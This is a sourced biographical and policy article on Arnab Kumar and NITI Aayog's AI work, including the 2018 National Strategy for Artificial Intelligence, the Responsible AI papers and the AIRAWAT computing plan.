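# Arnab Kumar: His Career and His Work on AI Policy at NITI Aayog

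## Education and career, from Oracle and Deutsche Bank to NITI Aayog and Uber

Arnab Kumar is an Indian business executive who worked on technology policy for the Indian government until 2020. He came to government from software and investment banking. At NITI Aayog, the government's policy institution, he set up and led the Frontier Technologies practice, which covered artificial intelligence (AI), blockchain and financial technology (fintech). He is known mainly for helping write the 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence and for speaking publicly on behalf of Aarogya Setu, India's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, in spring 2020. Since leaving government, he has worked for the technology investor Prosus, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the ride-hailing company Uber.

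Most public information about Kumar's career comes from short biographies published by employers and event hosts. These are consistent about where he worked, but they seldom give dates and they differ on some important details, so several entries in this timeline give only the earliest or latest possible date.

| Dates | Position |
|---|---|
| Working by about 2006 | Product teams at Oracle, then investment banking at Deutsche Bank |
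| Around 2016 | Founding manager, Atal Innovation Mission, NITI Aayog |
| Until some time between 27 April and October 2020 | Program Director, Frontier Technologies, NITI Aayog |
| From April 2019, for ten weeks | Chevening CRISP fellow, Oxford |
| After NITI Aayog | India director, fintech investments and strategy, Prosus |
| Until 2023 at the latest | Director, India market expansion, Coinbase |
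| From July 2023 | Director of Business Development, India and South Asia, Uber |

### What NITI Aayog is

India's Cabinet created NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, in January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, set up in 1950. In the founding resolution, published on the PMIndia website, the Cabinet described it as a think tank that would give the central and state governments "strategic and technical advice". The prime minister chairs it, the states' chief ministers sit on its Governing Council, and its chief executive holds the rank of Secretary to the government.

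None of the thirteen objectives in the resolution gives NITI Aayog the power to make law, regulate an industry or hand out public money. The Planning Commission had more leverage, and used its budgetary powers to approve the states' development plans (The India Forum, 2025). IAS Gyan's *NITI AAYOG EXPLAINED*, a guide for civil-service exam candidates, states that the authority to distribute funds now lies solely with the Finance Ministry. A NITI Aayog strategy is therefore not binding, and takes effect only if a ministry adopts it and someone else funds it.

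Besides writing papers, NITI Aayog aims to design programmes and monitor their performance. Its *Objectives and Features* lists the Atal Innovation Mission as its flagship initiative, and Kumar's first government job was at that mission.

### Education and the private sector

Kumar studied at the Birla Institute of Technology in Mesra, an engineering university near Ranchi in eastern India, and at the Indian School of Business in Hyderabad. *Arnab Kumar*, a profile in The Org's online directory of company staff, lists the Hyderabad course as the Post Graduate Program in Management. He also holds the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) designation, a professional qualification in investment analysis. His biographies do not state his subject at Mesra or the year he finished at either institution.

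It is unclear what Kumar studied at Columbia Business School in New York. Two biographies from his government years call him an alumnus but don't name a degree: Salzburg Global's *Arnab Kumar*, from a non-profit that convenes policy meetings, and TERI's *Arnab Kumar*, from The Energy and Resources Institute in Delhi. The Org lists Columbia under "fellowships and certificates", next to St Cross College, Oxford, where he spent only a few weeks. Uber's statement introducing him, which became Autocar Pro's *Uber appoints Arnab Kumar as Director of Business Development* (2023), mentions Mesra, Hyderabad and the CFA charter but not Columbia. Uber would probably have mentioned a Columbia MBA. He most likely took a short course leading to a certificate. An exchange term during his Hyderabad course would also fit, although no biography mentions one.

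Uber credited him in August 2023 with over 17 years' experience in technology and finance, which means he started working in 2006 or a little earlier. His first employer seems to have been Oracle, the American business-software company. Salzburg Global and TERI both say he led product teams there across three locations, while The Org describes the work as project leadership at Oracle Financials, the company's accounting software. He may well have done both, since product leads usually decide what the software should do and project leads see that an agreed piece of work gets finished.

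He then became an investment banker at Deutsche Bank, working on mergers and acquisitions and on raising equity and debt, mostly for financial institutions, fintech firms and technology companies. The two biographies from his time in government list New York, Hong Kong and Singapore as his locations, while Uber's statement lists only Singapore and New York. Uber may have left out Hong Kong to save space if his posting there was short.

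The discrepancy in the size of his deals is harder to resolve. In nearly the same words, Salzburg Global credits him with raising more than USD 20bn and TERI with more than USD 30bn. Both can technically be true, but anyone who could vouch for the higher figure would have used it. New deals cannot explain the difference, because both biographies mention a 2019 fellowship and so were written after he left banking. Neither lists the deals. Bankers also commonly count the full value of every transaction they worked on, however large the team, so even a firm total would be a poor measure of his own contribution. He can safely be said to have worked on deals worth many billions of dollars.

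### The Atal Innovation Mission

Kumar joined NITI Aayog as founding manager of the Atal Innovation Mission, a government programme to encourage invention and new businesses in schools, universities and companies. No biography gives his starting date, but as founding manager he must have arrived around the time the mission began. *Atal Innovation Mission (AIM)* (2022), a factsheet from PIB, the government's press office, dates the mission to 2016 and reports that it celebrated six years in February 2022.

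The best-known part of the mission is its tinkering laboratories, school workshops where pupils in grades 6 to 12 can use 3D printers, robotics tools and electronics kits. NITI Aayog's *Guidelines for setting up of Tinkering Laboratories under Atal Innovation Mission* (2016), published that May, suggests that the mission was recruiting schools early on. The mission also funds incubators, which give start-ups space, advice and funding. By December 2021, according to PIB, it had set up more than 9,500 school laboratories, and its 68 operating incubators had supported over 2,200 start-ups. Atal Innovation Mission's *Meet our Mission Director* later put the number of laboratories at 10,000.

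Kumar had moved on long before those totals were reached. Salzburg Global credits him with strategy for the tinkering laboratories and for an "early-stage technology fund". The laboratories plainly became a large programme. The fund is harder to trace. The press office's factsheet lists six initiatives, and although some give grants to start-ups, none goes by that description. The title "founding manager" means that Kumar helped to build the programme from the start but does not mean that he headed it, since that is the mission director's role.

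### Program Director, Frontier Technologies

After the mission, Kumar set up the Frontier Technologies practice as its Program Director. TERI's biography lists its fields as AI, fintech and blockchain, the technology of shared tamper-resistant ledgers; Salzburg Global's adds the digital economy. Alongside the AI strategy, the practice ran pilot projects in health care and supply chains. Kumar also helped draft a national e-commerce policy, according to TERI, and developed draft guidelines on crowdfunding and other new ways for companies to raise capital.

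Biographies of Kumar differ on how much authority the post carried. Salzburg Global writes that he "drives NITI Aayog's strategy, policy and implementation initiatives" in these fields, while TERI writes that he leads those of the Government of India. The narrower wording is better because NITI Aayog advises the government, and a program director there could not direct what the ministries did about AI.

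NITI Aayog now has a unit with a similar name, the *Frontier Tech Hub*, which lists Debjani Ghosh as its chief architect. None of Kumar's biographies connects him with the hub.

In 2019 he took up a Chevening fellowship in Oxford, usually known as CRISP. The British foreign ministry pays for the fellowship, which brings mid-career people from India and Sri Lanka to St Cross College to study science policy, innovation and leadership. Applicants needed at least seven years' work experience. That year's round began in April and ran for ten weeks, according to Opportunity Desk's *Chevening Research Science and Innovation Leadership Fellowship (CRISP) 2019* (2018), so Kumar would have been away from Delhi for much of the spring. Chevening describes a programme of classes, visits to British institutions and businesses, and a business plan that each fellow researches and presents. The programme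 does not lead to a degree, and St Cross College's *Chevening Fellowships* classes the fellows as academic visitors, so "Oxford" on his profile does not indicate an Oxford qualification.

No published source says when Kumar left government. MediaNama, an Indian news site that covers technology policy, interviewed him about the Aarogya Setu app on 27 April 2020 and called him "the then Program Director" in an article that October. He therefore left between those dates, while the argument over the app was still going on. Neither the biographies nor Uber's statement gives a reason. Salzburg Global's page, marked as updated in September 2025, still lists him at NITI Aayog, although Uber had hired him two years earlier.

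### Prosus, Coinbase and Uber

Kumar next worked for Prosus, a Dutch company that invests in consumer internet businesses. The Org gives his title as India Director of FinTech Investments & Strategy, and according to Uber's statement, he led the company's Indian fintech investments and strategic initiatives. Uber also described Prosus as "formerly known as Naspers", but Naspers is its parent company. None of these accounts names a company he invested in. The Next Web's *Prosus is putting $100mn into Navi* describes a recent example of this type of deal, made years after Kumar left, in an Indian company that has a strong position in digital payments and sells its users other products.

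At Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, he was Director of India Market Expansion. Uber wrote that he had been "building the India operations", while Telangana Today's *Uber Appoints new director of business development for India, South Asia* (2023) used the word "founding". In May 2022 Coinbase also hired Durgesh Kaushik, the former head of Snap in India, under the more senior title of senior director for market expansion. Tech Observer's *Crypto exchange Coinbase onboards Durgesh Kaushik as head of emerging markets* (2022) lists scaling up the Indian business among Kaushik's duties.

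India was a difficult market for Coinbase. In 2022 the company let Indian customers deposit rupees through the Unified Payments Interface, the country's main instant payment system, but stopped within days. Cointelegraph's *Coinbase launches rupee bank rails in India after FIU nod* reports that the company has since registered with India's Financial Intelligence Unit and reopened rupee deposits by another route. Kumar's dates at Coinbase are not public, so it is unclear whether he was there for the failed launch, but he had left by the time the business recovered.

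He joined Uber in July 2023, according to The Org, and the company announced it on 24 August. As Director of Business Development for India and South Asia, he looks for commercial partners. When Uber earlier gave the same post to Abhishek Kumar (People Matters, *Abhishek Kumar to lead business development for Uber India*), it described the job as finding and growing commercial relationships that serve customers better and widen the company's reach. The two are easy to confuse in a search because they share a surname.

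Much of the partnership work in 2023 concerned electric vehicles. Uber was dealing with fleet owners, lenders, charging companies and government bodies, and Tata Motors had agreed earlier that year, before Kumar joined, to supply 25,000 electric cars to fleets on Uber's platform, according to CRN India's *Uber appoints Arnab Kumar as Director of Business Development*. Kumar's experience in banking and government suited a job that involved both financiers and officials, and Prabhjeet Singh, then Uber's president for the region, cited Kumar's time at NITI Aayog when he welcomed him.

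Kumar probably still holds the post in December 2026. The Org lists him in it on an undated page, and neither he nor Uber appears to have announced a move. This is weak evidence, because other sources have kept his NITI Aayog title long after he left that job. The leadership above him has changed. Singh left in 2026 to run OpenAI's Indian business, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Names Ex-Uber India President Prabhjeet Singh as India MD*, and Rakesh Ranjan takes over as regional president on 4 January 2027, according to VCCircle's *Uber appoints Allen Online CEO as president for India and South Asia* (2026).

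### How NITI Aayog credits its writers

Both government-era biographies say that Kumar "co-authored" NITI Aayog's 2018 *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. NITI Aayog does not use that word, and it issued the strategy under its own name, with no byline. In the signed acknowledgements, Anna Roy, its Advisor (Industry), wrote that Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru had made "valuable contributions" in writing the report, and that Avik Sarkar, Ashish Nayan and Kartikeya Asthana had provided "inputs".

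The page then thanks many outsiders, including P. Anandan and his team at the Wadhwani Institute for AI, Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab, and several companies, among them Nvidia, Intel, IBM and McKinsey. It mentions the consultancy Accenture a second time for its "special contribution" to producing the report.

This is good evidence that Kumar helped to write the strategy, because a named official said so in the document itself and distinguished the people who wrote it from those who supplied material. His name also comes first in a list that is not alphabetical by first name or surname, which suggests either seniority or a larger share of the work.

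The credit does not show who wrote each chapter, who had final say over the text, or whether a particular proposal came from Kumar, a colleague or one of the companies. Roy signed the page and Kumar did not, so she may well have been in charge of the paper. "Co-authored" is a fair description of Kumar's part if at least three other staff members are also counted as co-authors.

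## The 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence and its link to the Responsible AI papers

NITI Aayog wrote its AI strategy because the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, told it in his 2018–19 budget speech to set up a national programme on AI. The discussion had started earlier. According to FactorDaily, an Indian technology news site, NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, chaired a first meeting about a year before the strategy came out, and for months afterwards officials, academics and companies debated whether India needed AI at all. NITI Aayog published the strategy in June 2018 as a discussion paper, under the slogan #AIforAll.

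Anna Roy, who had credited Kumar and three colleagues with writing the strategy, spoke for it in public. FactorDaily called it "the Roy-led discussion paper" and quoted her at length but not Kumar, which supports the view that she was in charge.

### Why the state should lead

The case for a national strategy starts from the claim that companies adopt AI where it raises their revenue. Banks and manufacturers had therefore moved before agriculture, which a McKinsey analysis cited by NITI Aayog put in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI. Yet a tool that warns smallholders of a pest attack also protects people who buy food, and the company that builds it cannot charge them for that. Markets tend to invest too little where such benefits to third parties, which economists call externalities, are large. Roy told FactorDaily that in these sectors "we cannot depend on private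 motive to deploy AI".

NITI Aayog chose five sectors in which the government should lead: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transport. It gave its most concrete evidence on health care. India had 0.76 doctors per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends one. Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai registered more than 67,000 new cancer patients in 2015, and over a fifth of them came from four states in the north and east, travelling more than 1,800 km on average. Software that helps a nurse or technician screen patients locally could spare some of them the journey or catch the disease earlier.

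The argument is weaker for mobility. The strategy reports that most of the world's large AI investments in the previous two years had gone into autonomous vehicles, so transport was not short of private money. The state might still want to act there for a different reason, to reduce accidents and congestion.

In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a critique from the Indian research organisation the Centre for Internet and Society, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues objected to what the list left out. They wanted it to include manufacturing and services because of the effects on jobs, safety and privacy. They also wanted it to cover defence, which India could hardly ignore while chairing international talks on autonomous weapons, and technology for disabled people, which an earlier government task force had made one of its ten areas. NITI Aayog's argument about markets explains why the list omitted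 manufacturing, where companies were already buying AI, but not why it omitted disability, where the social benefit is large and the paying market often small.

In the strategy, NITI Aayog accepted that India was some way from producing pioneering AI and recommended adapting existing technology to Indian needs, which it called the late-mover's advantage. India could then be an "AI garage" for developing countries with similar problems. For example, a system that diagnoses tuberculosis early could be refined in India and then used in Africa or South East Asia. Abraham and colleagues objected to a related description of India as an "ideal test-bed", because the country had no comprehensive privacy law at the time and they did not want Indians to be test subjects for technologies whose effects nobody knew.

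### Five barriers and two kinds of research centre

In its summary, NITI Aayog named five barriers to AI in India:

- too few people with expertise in AI research and its uses
- poor access to usable data
- high costs and low awareness among potential users
- weak rules on privacy and security, including on making data anonymous
- little collaboration between the organisations involved

A later chapter gives six. It leaves out collaboration, separates research from skills and adds an "unattractive" intellectual property system. The difference has little effect on the proposals, but it suggests that several people wrote the paper and nobody fully reconciled their chapters.

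The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence cited a survey of LinkedIn profiles that found 386 AI researchers with doctorates in India, out of 22,000 worldwide. India ranked fifth for the number of AI publications between 2010 and 2016 but nineteenth on a measure that accounts for how often they are cited. From conversations with leading researchers, the strategy concluded that fewer than 50 people in the country were doing serious work in the field.

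NITI Aayog proposed two types of institute in response. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research, starting at established institutions such as the Indian Institute of Science and the best of the Indian Institutes of Technology. Applicants would have to show that they had enough staff for a viable centre, and those chosen would mentor weaker institutes. To find those staff, the government would recruit academics from abroad, particularly Indians, and offer fellowships to doctoral students who would otherwise leave.

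Industry-led International Centres of Transformational AI (ICTAIs) would turn research into products for the five sectors. A non-profit company, ICTAI Inc., would choose and fund the centres, and private-sector members would hold a majority on its management team. Each centre would have one corporate partner, which would provide money in return for high-quality training data, computing facilities and the option of taking a share in the centre. The COREs would supply the ICTAIs with new technology, and both would use AIRAWAT, a proposed shared computing facility.

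The plan is weakest on what the public would get back. Abraham and colleagues noted that it took no account of open-source software, open standards or open data, which they regarded as principles of publicly funded research. If the government funds a centre and supplies the data, but a company part-owns the centre and patents the results, other start-ups may have to pay for technology that taxpayers helped finance. NITI Aayog left the intellectual property model for later.

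### The National AI Marketplace

The most unusual proposal was a National AI Marketplace, meant to help small firms compete with companies such as Google and Facebook that already hold large amounts of data. A start-up can rarely collect data, label it, train a model and find customers all at once. The marketplace would have three parts and let different firms do each job and trade the results.

NITI Aayog used diagnostic centres as an example of how this would work. A centre may hold thousands of medical scans but employ nobody who can build an AI system. It could sell access to the scans on the data marketplace, with its patients' consent. A start-up that bought access would need the scans labelled to show which contain signs of disease, and would hire people to do this through the annotation marketplace. Untrained people can label photographs of everyday objects, but for scans the strategy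 called for students or professionals, with several people labelling each image and experts checking the results. The start-up would then train a model and offer it to hospitals on the marketplace for deployable models, probably charging for each use.

Data is hard to sell because a copy is worth as much as the original. A buyer could resell the scans without paying the diagnostic centre or its patients. The strategy's solution was blockchain, which Kumar's practice also covered. A shared ledger would record who had bought what, without a central body storing everyone's data. This would help prove who was entitled to use a dataset, but it would not stop a buyer from passing on a copy outside the marketplace, so the scheme would still need contracts, regulation and enforcement.

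The strategy also left the government's role unsettled. NITI Aayog wrote that the state was not equipped to build such marketplaces and should set standards for private operators. It then suggested that the government might make "an initial effort" to build the platform, and elsewhere that the government should co-fund all three parts.

Asheeta Regidi, a technology lawyer writing for the news site Firstpost, raised a more serious problem in *Niti Aayog's Paper on AI is a good first step* (2018). She pointed out that the proposal addressed the concerns of data suppliers and buyers much more fully than those of the people whom the data describes. She asked how the marketplace would obtain these people's consent, and whether they could later see their data or have it erased. The strategy requires consent and raises the possibility of paying patients, but it does not explain how someone could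 withdraw a scan after companies had trained models on it.

### The ethics chapter

The chapter on ethics, privacy and security takes up five of the strategy's roughly 115 pages. It begins by pointing out that officials, judges and managers are biased too, so an algorithm may treat people better than the person it replaces. NITI Aayog still wanted much higher standards for AI tools.

The National Strategy rejected the idea, which it considered common among developers, that algorithms are neutral because they rely on data. Existing data can contain old prejudices and reinforce them. The strategy proposed finding the biases in each application, assessing the damage and reducing it, until researchers developed a better approach. It correctly called this method reactive, because some people will already have lost a loan or a job before anyone checks for bias. Abraham and colleagues proposed tools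 that could work earlier, including certification and assessments of a system's discriminatory effects. They also noted that there are several definitions of fairness and that a developer often has to choose between them, which the strategy's chapter does not mention.

The next problem was the "black box", a system whose users can see its inputs and outputs but not how it reached its answer. NITI Aayog did not want to make developers disclose their code, because few customers could understand it and people who knew exactly which factors counted might game the system. It preferred "explainability", a system's ability to give reasons for its decisions, and pointed to a research programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency.

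That answer suits a customer better than a court. Someone refused a welfare payment may not be able to read code, but an independent expert can read it for them. Abraham and colleagues therefore argued that AI used by the government should be open to public audit, especially where it affects fundamental rights. They also argued that developers should sometimes have to produce the source code as well as an explanation.

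On privacy, NITI Aayog recommended seven steps. India should pass a data protection law, based on principles that a committee under Justice Srikrishna was developing, and add rules for particular sectors. It should keep its law in line with foreign ones such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Developers should follow international standards and regulate themselves, using privacy risk assessments. The last two steps were a public awareness campaign in several languages and research into methods such as differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from published results, whatever other information they have.

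Abraham and colleagues criticised the chapter for ignoring data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary) and the right to an explanation. This is slightly unfair, because the strategy lists data minimisation among the Srikrishna committee's principles and notes that French law gives people a right to an explanation of administrative decisions made by algorithm. But it does not develop either idea, and they were right that it offers no remedy to people whose privacy a company or ministry has violated. They were also alarmed by its section on smart cities, which suggests advanced surveillance and the monitoring of social media for public safety without insisting on legal limits. Roy told FactorDaily that ethics and privacy had to be balanced against the use of data, and that "we don't want privacy to be over hyped".

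The pages headed "Security in AI" are really about accountability. NITI Aayog wanted less argument over whom to blame and more effort to find out which component had failed, as happens after an air crash. It then put forward a possible framework for liability with four parts:

- **Negligence:** a developer would be liable only if it had been careless. Under the alternative, strict liability, it would have to pay for damage its product caused even if it had taken every precaution.
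- **Safe harbours:** developers that had taken appropriate steps to design, test and monitor a product would have limited liability or none.
- **Proportionate damages:** each party would pay for its own share of the harm, and an injured person could not recover the whole sum from one of them.
- **Actual harm:** nobody could sue over speculative damage or a fear of future damage.

All four parts favour the developer. Regidi observed that developers would assess the risks of their own products without an independent check, and that a rule requiring actual harm works badly for invasions of privacy, where harm may be hard to show. Abraham and colleagues argued that safe harbours should not be introduced until there were proper testing standards for uses such as health care and autonomous transport. They also wanted compulsory off-switches for AI systems that move in the physical world, and human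 control wherever there were significant risks to safety or rights.

The framework is also hard to reconcile with the chapter's account of the black box. To win a negligence case, an injured person normally has to show what the developer did wrong, which is very difficult if nobody can tell how the system reached its decision. The comparison with aviation could have helped if NITI Aayog had proposed an independent body to investigate AI accidents.

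The strategy recommended a consortium of ethics councils, one at each CORE, to oversee research and define standard practice along the lines of OpenAI's charter. Its closing table of actions also included councils at the ICTAIs. The councils would have no authority over a bank, hospital or police force that bought its AI from outside these centres.

The strategy has very little on more advanced AI. In its technical introduction, it defines general AI as a system that can do a wide range of tasks in many environments, and superintelligence as AI that has surpassed human intelligence, "if it ever does". It reports that most experts thought general AI was a long way off. It also lists general AI as a possible research topic for the COREs, but its ethics chapter does not discuss the risks of general AI.

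### The "essential pre-read" and Kumar's own comments

Some critics wanted more detail, but Kant had already explained in his introduction that the paper, which he called an "essential pre-read", deliberately avoided specifics on execution and cost because these needed wider consultation. Roy likewise told FactorDaily that each recommendation would need its own consultation. However, Abraham and colleagues pointed out that NITI Aayog had released the paper quietly and had not invited public comments.

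The answer is reasonably convincing on money, although the paper does contain some figures: Rs 50–100 crore (a crore is ten million) for each CORE and Rs 200–500 crore for each ICTAI over its first five years. It is less convincing on the ethics chapter. Choosing negligence over strict liability is a question of principle, and NITI Aayog could have set out the case for each in a discussion paper without estimating any costs.

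There is little record of what Kumar himself said about the strategy. Emerj, an American AI research company, interviewed him for its business podcast on 6 June 2019. The episode notes (Emerj, 2019) list three topics: where a country should first apply AI to gain momentum and data it can use elsewhere, why governments need a vision of the capabilities they want, and what companies could learn from his work on a national strategy. These topics fit the strategy's emphasis on choosing sectors and building up data, but the notes do not quote him or describe his answers. The page for another podcast with him, Network Capital's *Principles of Institution Building*, gives only a biography. Kumar does not appear to have made any public statement about AI safety or the long-term risks of AI.

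### The Responsible AI papers

NITI Aayog returned to ethics in a separate series of papers on "responsible AI", with the World Economic Forum as its partner. *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), published in February, refers to 15 months of consultations, so they began around November 2019. A first draft, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), went to a meeting of experts on 21 July 2020, and a second, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, was open for comments until 15 January 2021. The second part of the series, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), followed in August and dealt with how to put the principles into practice.

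NITI Aayog derived seven principles from the Indian Constitution and first listed them in the July 2020 draft. AI should be safe and reliable, treat people in the same circumstances equally, and not deny anyone an opportunity because of their religion, caste, sex or other identity. Developers should protect the data they use for training, keep records that outsiders can audit as far as possible, and accept responsibility for what they build. The last principle, that AI should promote "positive human values" and not disturb social harmony, is by far the vaguest. A government could use it to justify restricting almost any system it disliked.

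Part 2 recommends regulating AI according to risk. Companies could regulate themselves where little harm was likely, while dangerous uses would face more scrutiny. A new advisory Council for Ethics and Technology would help existing regulators, and public bodies would have to require responsible practices when buying AI systems.

These papers addressed several objections to the 2018 strategy. NITI Aayog invited comments on both drafts, accepted outside audits in principle and distinguished between high-risk and low-risk uses. It may have been responding to its critics, since the second draft cites a report on AI in health care by "CIS", presumably the Centre for Internet and Society. But foreign governments were moving in the same direction, and the July 2020 draft reviews rules in Singapore, the European Union and the United States. The papers are narrower than the strategy on advanced AI.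 Part 1 covers only systems built for specific tasks and explicitly excludes general AI and superintelligence.

Neither final paper mentions Kumar in its acknowledgements. In Part 1, Roy credits Rohit Satish and Tanay Mahindru, one of Kumar's fellow writers in 2018, with writing the report. In Part 2, she credits Satish and Preeti Syal and thanks Mahindru for his support. The July 2020 draft names no authors, and the second draft thanks only outside reviewers. Both drafts ask readers to send comments to Roy.

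It would therefore be wrong to call Kumar an author of the Responsible AI papers. He may have contributed to their early stages, because he ran the Frontier Technologies practice when the consultations began and stayed for at least the first five months or so. Nobody recorded any such contribution, although Roy thanked Mahindru in Part 2 for help short of authorship. Kumar's documented connection is through the 2018 strategy, which the World Economic Forum's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* describes as the basis for the later work. Roy and Mahindru are the people who demonstrably worked on both the strategy and the papers.

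More recent Indian writing on AI governance keeps the same themes. *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026) credits the 2018 strategy with introducing the doctrine of "AI for All". *Vigyan Dhara* describes a concept note from the government's Principal Scientific Adviser that calls for regulations and standards, stresses transparency, accountability and fairness, and seeks to balance innovation against risk. The 2021 papers had the same aims, but most codes of AI ethics do too, so the resemblance alone does not show that current policy derives from the papers.

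## The AI funding proposal, the computing and blockchain papers, and the pilot projects

In May 2019, NITI Aayog asked the Cabinet for Rs 7,500 crore to carry out its AI strategy. According to Swarajya's *NITI Aayog unveils Rs 7500 crore mega plan*, NITI Aayog wanted to spend the money over three years on five COREs for basic research, 20 ICTAIs for applied research and the AIRAWAT computing facility. Most of it would probably have gone to the ICTAIs. At the strategy's estimate of Rs 200–500 crore each, the 20 ICTAIs would have cost Rs 4,000–10,000 crore, while the five COREs would have cost at most Rs 500 crore.

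According to his Salzburg Global biography, Kumar was "driving the architecture" of a proposed USD 1bn national AI programme. This must be the same proposal, since Rs 7,500 crore was then a little over a billion dollars. The phrase is vague, but it may mean that he worked out how the institutes, the computer and the funding would fit together. News reports on the proposal quote unnamed NITI Aayog officials, so they cannot confirm his role.

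### The dispute with MeitY

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was already planning a national AI programme. In 2018 it had set up four committees to study data platforms, skills, research, and legal and ethical problems, including cybersecurity. It then said it could run the programme for Rs 470–480 crore, about a sixteenth of what NITI Aayog wanted, according to Vivek Kumar in *NITI Aayog's Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Receives Clearance from The Finance Ministry*. The two estimates covered different plans, since MeitY planned a web portal, a national centre and trial applications in health and education, while NITI Aayog wanted 25 institutes and a supercomputer.

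MeitY had promised to open its national centre by July 2019. In June, Alawadhi and Roychoudhury reported in the newspaper Business Standard that the centre was stuck because it was unclear which department would lead it.

That September, the Expenditure Finance Committee, which vets large spending proposals, cleared Rs 7,000 crore for NITI Aayog's plan up to 2024–25. This was nearly the full sum proposed, but spread over about twice as long. Roychoudhury and Alawadhi expected the government to launch the programme soon. But the plan still needed Cabinet approval, and MeitY objected. The news site Entrackr carried a NITI Aayog official's reply that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry".

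The government then formed a committee to remove the overlap. K. VijayRaghavan, its principal scientific adviser, chaired the committee, and the members included NITI Aayog's chief executive and the top official at MeitY (Hunt, 2019, *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles*). In 2020 the government gave the programme to MeitY and left NITI Aayog to help with planning (Communications Today, *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*). A NITI Aayog official explained that the organisation was a think tank and seldom ran programmes, the Atal Innovation Mission being an exception. That was a sensible reading of its mandate, but the government could have reached it before two bodies prepared competing budgets.

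MeitY started drafting a new proposal of about the same size. The Cabinet did not approve a national AI programme on that scale until March 2024.

The strategy also influenced spending elsewhere. The planning minister, Rao Inderjit Singh, told parliament that the science department would follow the strategy's recommendations in the AI part of a research programme on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery and sensors (India Business and Trade, *National strategy for AI in the pipeline*).

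### The plan for AIRAWAT

NITI Aayog published *AIRAWAT*, its plan for the computer, in January 2020, before the government had settled the dispute. In the paper's acknowledgements, Anna Roy credited Kumar, Tanay Mahindru and Ira Saxena with helping to write it. NITI Aayog's website instead lists Rohit Singh and Mahindru as the authors. Roy's signed note is better evidence because it is part of the paper, while the website may only show who was responsible for the paper when it was uploaded.

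The plan is based on a difference between scientific computing and AI. Conventional supercomputers mostly run simulations and write out large amounts of results, while a computer training an AI system reads the same data repeatedly and adjusts the system's many numerical settings. This work suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. NITI Aayog found that India's supercomputers were unsuitable for AI, already full, and open to few people outside leading institutes and government bodies.

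India was also falling behind in supercomputing generally. In November 2019 it had two of the world's 500 fastest machines, down from five 18 months earlier, while China had 228. India's count fell because other countries had built so many faster machines that the speed needed to make the list had risen by about 60%, not because India had lost any computing power. NITI Aayog accepted that Indian researchers could rent computing from Amazon or Microsoft for small jobs, but it worried about sharing data with these companies and about high, unpredictable bandwidth costs.

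It therefore proposed one central facility that people anywhere in India could use as a cloud service, over an improved government research network. The COREs, ICTAIs, start-ups, students, other researchers and government organisations would all have access. NITI Aayog preferred a single site because several small ones would each need their own building and support staff, and none could handle a very large project.

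The proposed capacity was more than 100 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). NITI Aayog wrote that this would exceed India's top 20 supercomputers combined and put the country on a par with Europe and Japan. The comparison was misleading because the figure was in "AI petaflops". The usual rankings count calculations on 64-bit numbers, while AI work can often use 16-bit numbers, which the chips process much faster. The paper's appendix lists ABCI, a Japanese machine it recommends as a model, at 37 petaflops on the usual measure and 550 for AI, so AIRAWAT would have had about a fifth of ABCI's AI capacity.

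A task force drawn from several ministries would govern the facility and approve the access rules, the prices for users outside research, and every large project. An academic institution would host the machine, and a dean or senior professor there would approve small projects. A company chosen through an open tender would build and maintain the machine. A separate body would monitor everyone's performance, and a group of users would give advice.

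The plan does not explain how the task force should choose between a university and a start-up that want the same computing hours, although scarce computing was the reason for the project. It also assigns nobody to review the ethics of projects, even though it lists "security and surveillance" among the possible uses.

NITI Aayog gave no total cost for AIRAWAT. It listed the main expenses, such as processors, storage, software and staff, and left the prices to open bidding. The Rs 7,500 crore sometimes quoted as AIRAWAT's price was the budget for the whole programme, which covered new research institutes as well as a cloud platform, as Analytics India Magazine correctly reported. ABCI gives a better idea of the likely cost. Its owner raised USD 172 million (about Rs 1,200 crore at the time) for the machine, a prototype and a new data centre.

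### The machine and the IndiaAI Mission

NITI Aayog expected to have AIRAWAT running six months after the money was approved. A machine of that name ranked 75th in the Top 500 list of supercomputers in May 2023. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research organisation, hosts it in Pune, according to Governance Now's *India's AIRAWAT ranks 75th in Top 500 supercomputing list* (2023). The government announced on its IndiaAI (2023) website that this put India "atop the list of AI supercomputing nations worldwide", a claim that 75th place does not appear to support.

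The first version had a capacity of 200 AI petaflops, twice the 2020 minimum, with room to expand to 790, according to PIB. But the machine became outdated quickly, and by June 2026 C-DAC's best position had slipped to 211th, according to TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)*. The AIRAWAT paper had described this problem, which a single purchase could not solve.

Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government now pays private companies to supply GPUs, rather than building one public machine, and offers them to researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price. PIB's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024) announced the mission as a five-year programme under MeitY, and *Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*, on the prime minister's website, gave its budget as Rs 10,371.92 crore. NITI Aayog had American providers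 in mind when it rejected commercial clouds in 2020, whereas the mission's suppliers include Indian companies such as Tata Communications and Jio Platforms.

PIB put the number of GPUs at 38,000 in December 2025, nearly four times the original target. In August 2026, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) still gave the number as "more than 38,000", and by October the government was seeking another 10,000. The government has also ordered a system of about 1,100 petaflops for a government data centre in Delhi. This system is closer to the original idea of AIRAWAT.

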